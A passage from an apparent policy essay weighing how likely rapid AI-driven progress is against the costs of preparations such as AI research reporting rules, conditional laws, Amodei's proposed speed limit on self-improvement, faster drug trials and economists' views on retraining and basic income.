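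AI company leaders already have this problem. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington was losing patience with them and that they were becoming a political liability. They can reduce the damage by giving a probability with each warning, since a decade without the predicted progress would refute "this is coming" but not a forecast of 8%. Preparations that are useful even if the progress doesn't happen are also safer politically, because nobody has to explain afterward why the money was wasted.

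Slowing AI down has a much bigger downside, because it also delays the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

By a rough calculation, the probability needed to justify a pause could be high. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development expects, a one-year pause would leave a $30 trillion economy $150 billion smaller. If the gap lasted ten years, the total would be $1.5 trillion. A pause that avoided $3 trillion of damage would then need a probability of at least 50% to be worthwhile. The cost might be lower, because businesses could keep adopting existing models during the pause.

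A higher probability of a century of progress in a decade or two can strengthen the case against a pause as well as the case for one. A pause could prevent more harm, but it could also delay more benefits, including a century's worth of cures. A forecaster who gives the event a 60% chance and expects it to go well has less reason to want a pause than one who gives it 20% and expects it to go badly.

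The rule also gives strange answers when the stakes are enormous. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, human extinction is a loss of $80 quadrillion. A project with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it would be worth $80 million. Almost anyone with a frightening story could claim a chance that small, and counting future generations would justify even larger sums. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

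I don't think this undermines the case for preparing, but it does rule out some arguments for it. Nobody can tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, and nobody can be sure that a project justified by such a small chance wouldn't *raise* the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it. In the survey about extinction, changing the answer format moved a tiny probability by a factor of 750,000. A planner can reasonably ignore any proposal that depends on numbers like these. The proposal for the agency doesn't depend on them, because the agency pays for itself at a probability of 2% and an ordinary loss of $100 billion.

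Even the skeptic's 0.35% is not tiny in this sense. People insure their homes although the chance of a fire in any given year is well below 1%. The comparison is imperfect because an insurer has to pay after a fire, whereas preparations for a century of progress might fail when we need them.

### What is worth doing at 2%, and what needs 60%?

Preparations often have ordinary uses, which lower the threshold. If the $2 billion agency also produced $1.5 billion of benefits by testing everyday products faster, its net cost would be only $0.5 billion and the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.5%. If the ordinary benefits exceeded $2 billion, the agency would be worth having even if a century of progress were impossible.

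| Measure | Value if progress stays ordinary | Cost if progress stays ordinary | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular data on how much AI research AI does | Better forecasts and better-aimed rules | Paperwork and some lost secrecy | Very low |
| Faster government decisions | Useful in any emergency | Some mistakes made in haste | Very low |
| Stronger defenses against epidemics and cyberattacks | High, since both already happen | Moderate spending | Low |
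| Laws drafted now that take effect only at a trigger | Small | Legislators' time | Low |
| A pause in AI development | Time to make AI safer | A year or more of lost benefits | High |
| Moving most taxes from wages to capital | Uncertain | Disruption, and perhaps less investment | High |

Faster government decisions matter because faster events would leave less time to decide. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted only 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and the other participants had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

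Public finances are harder to prepare because the right changes depend on how AI affects the economy, and a tax system rebuilt for one outcome could be badly wrong for another. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income going to the owners of capital. Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue and make government debt easier to carry, while mass layoffs would reduce revenue and increase spending.

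Conditional laws avoid some of this difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest restrictions on space resources that would begin only after an intelligence explosion had started or the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of Earth's. A legislature could likewise pass higher taxes on capital that take effect only if wages fall below a set share of national income. Such a law would do almost no harm if wages never fell that far.

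### Preparing tools in advance

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance and act as evidence comes in. They set three priorities: finding out how far AI companies have automated their own research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and helping society adapt to one.

The cheapest step is to gather more information about how AI companies use AI in their own research. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this or don't specify what to report. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report standard figures on the share of research that AI does, the pace of improvement and how they divide spending between staff and computing power. These figures would help to settle whether a software feedback loop can accelerate, which would improve the probability estimate. Inspectors could work inside the companies,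 as they already do at American nuclear plants.

The measures for constraining an explosion vary much more in their drawbacks. Running war games and developing ways to verify an international agreement would have only minor drawbacks. So would preparing to halt particular AI research jobs in a data center, as long as nobody had to use that power. Limiting how much AI may improve in a given period could have major drawbacks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favorite.

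To help society adapt, they recommend emergency plans, medical defenses against AI-enabled biological threats and safe ways to use AI in government. They also want legal safeguards on the government's use of AI, and such safeguards can take years to establish. By the table's reasoning, most of this work would be worth starting at a probability of 2%.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further on slowing AI down but rejects a pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He outlines five principles for a law on the most advanced AI:

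- Companies assess the risks of each new model when they begin training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine every such model, and the government can block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law also moderates how fast AI advances across the whole industry.

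The speed limit might be a waiting period before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the length as 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days and has delayed training its next model from November to January.

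A 90-day wait would allow about four generations of self-improvement a year. If each generation doubled the quality of AI software, quality could still rise 16-fold a year, compared with about sixfold at the recent rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. But after the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate, quality would double about every two weeks without the rule, so the wait would slow progress greatly. The rule would be a fairly small burden today and have most of its effect if an explosion began, so it is worth considering at a much lower probability of an explosion than a pause would be.

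The wait might also be easy to get around. If it applied only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could make many small improvements, none of them significant by itself.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can afford the fixed costs of testing and audits, while businesses that make many small custom models can't. Karpf (2026) had raised a related worry in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

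Sacks's objection is strong against a law that covers every model but much weaker against one that covers only the most capable. Amodei's principles are for frontier companies, and Chan and colleagues likewise think strict reporting and auditing are most justified for companies at the frontier or above some capability threshold. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. A law that exempted small models would answer Sacks's objection but would not address that risk.

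Karpf's point is harder to answer, because a uniform wait could help the leader stay ahead by slowing its competitors. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are wrong. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, since a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

He also has to answer the worry that China would catch up. His plan combines the domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centers and better protection against theft. If those controls failed, American companies would still have to slow down, but the world would get less of the benefit.

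For now, the companies are regulating themselves. On September 29 they signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws two months later. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

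### Reforming institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think the debate pays too much attention to AI itself. They criticize the assumption that superintelligence would remove human and organizational obstacles. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defense against AI risks.

Kapoor and colleagues are just as critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They agree with the common skeptical point that clinical trials would hold back new drugs however quickly AI designed them, but call this "only the *starting point*" and ask how to make trials faster, for example by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

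The case for faster drug trials depends very little on the probability. They would save lives even if AI produced only a few more good drugs, and would matter far more if it produced thousands. But a badly designed fast trial could let a harmful drug through. Reforming a regulator can also take years, so, like the eight-year agency, the reform could come too late if the speed-up starts early.

### What economists would do

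Karger and colleagues asked the economists in their survey about six policies. Retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation was the clear favorite, with 72% in support. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes the program as credits of up to $25,000 a year for two years. The economists expected it to add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in 2030 if AI progress was rapid, and to keep about 2.8 million more people in the workforce. They gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law.

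They were less supportive of broader programs. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult had 37% support, and they expected it to lower workforce participation by two percentage points. Only 14% supported a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public, and 46% opposed a tax on computing power. The other two policies were more generous unemployment insurance, which would pay 75% of a worker's previous salary for up to 18 months, and a "Manhattan Project" that would spend about $120 billion a year on speeding up AI.

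Retraining makes sense if AI replaces some jobs but leaves plenty of others. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, many workers would have nothing to retrain for, and a basic income would make more sense. But paying $1,000 a month to roughly 265 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, over a tenth of the economy. That is hard to justify on a 5% chance, although a government could work out now how it would make the payments. The economists' preference for retraining is reasonable given how little they expect even rapid AI progress to raise growth.

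### How policy changes the probability

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what people choose to do and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll, as people sometimes imagine. The chance of a century of progress in a decade also depends on people's choices. Most high estimates, including MacAskill and Moorhouse's, assume that nobody agrees to slow AI down.

The proponent's 51% estimate in the earlier illustration included an 85% chance that nothing would interrupt the speed-up. If governments took the forecast seriously and began negotiating a long slowdown, that 85% might fall to 50% and the total to 30%. A decade without rapid technological progress would then be weak evidence that the proponent had been wrong about AI.

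Amodei's waiting period would probably lower the total by much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case needs AI research effort to grow only fivefold a year, which a 90-day wait would allow. Other policies would raise the probability. The "Manhattan Project" could bring AGI forward, and faster clinical trials would remove one of the main reasons to doubt that a speed-up would follow.

A government deciding whether to pause needs the probability if nobody pauses. For the proponent, that is the 80% chance of AGI multiplied by the 75% chance of a speed-up, or 60%, before allowing for catastrophes. The proponent's revised estimate is 30% only because the proponent expects a slowdown. If the threshold for a pause is 50%, as in the calculation above, a government that used the revised estimate would decide against pausing because of a slowdown already assumed in the estimate.
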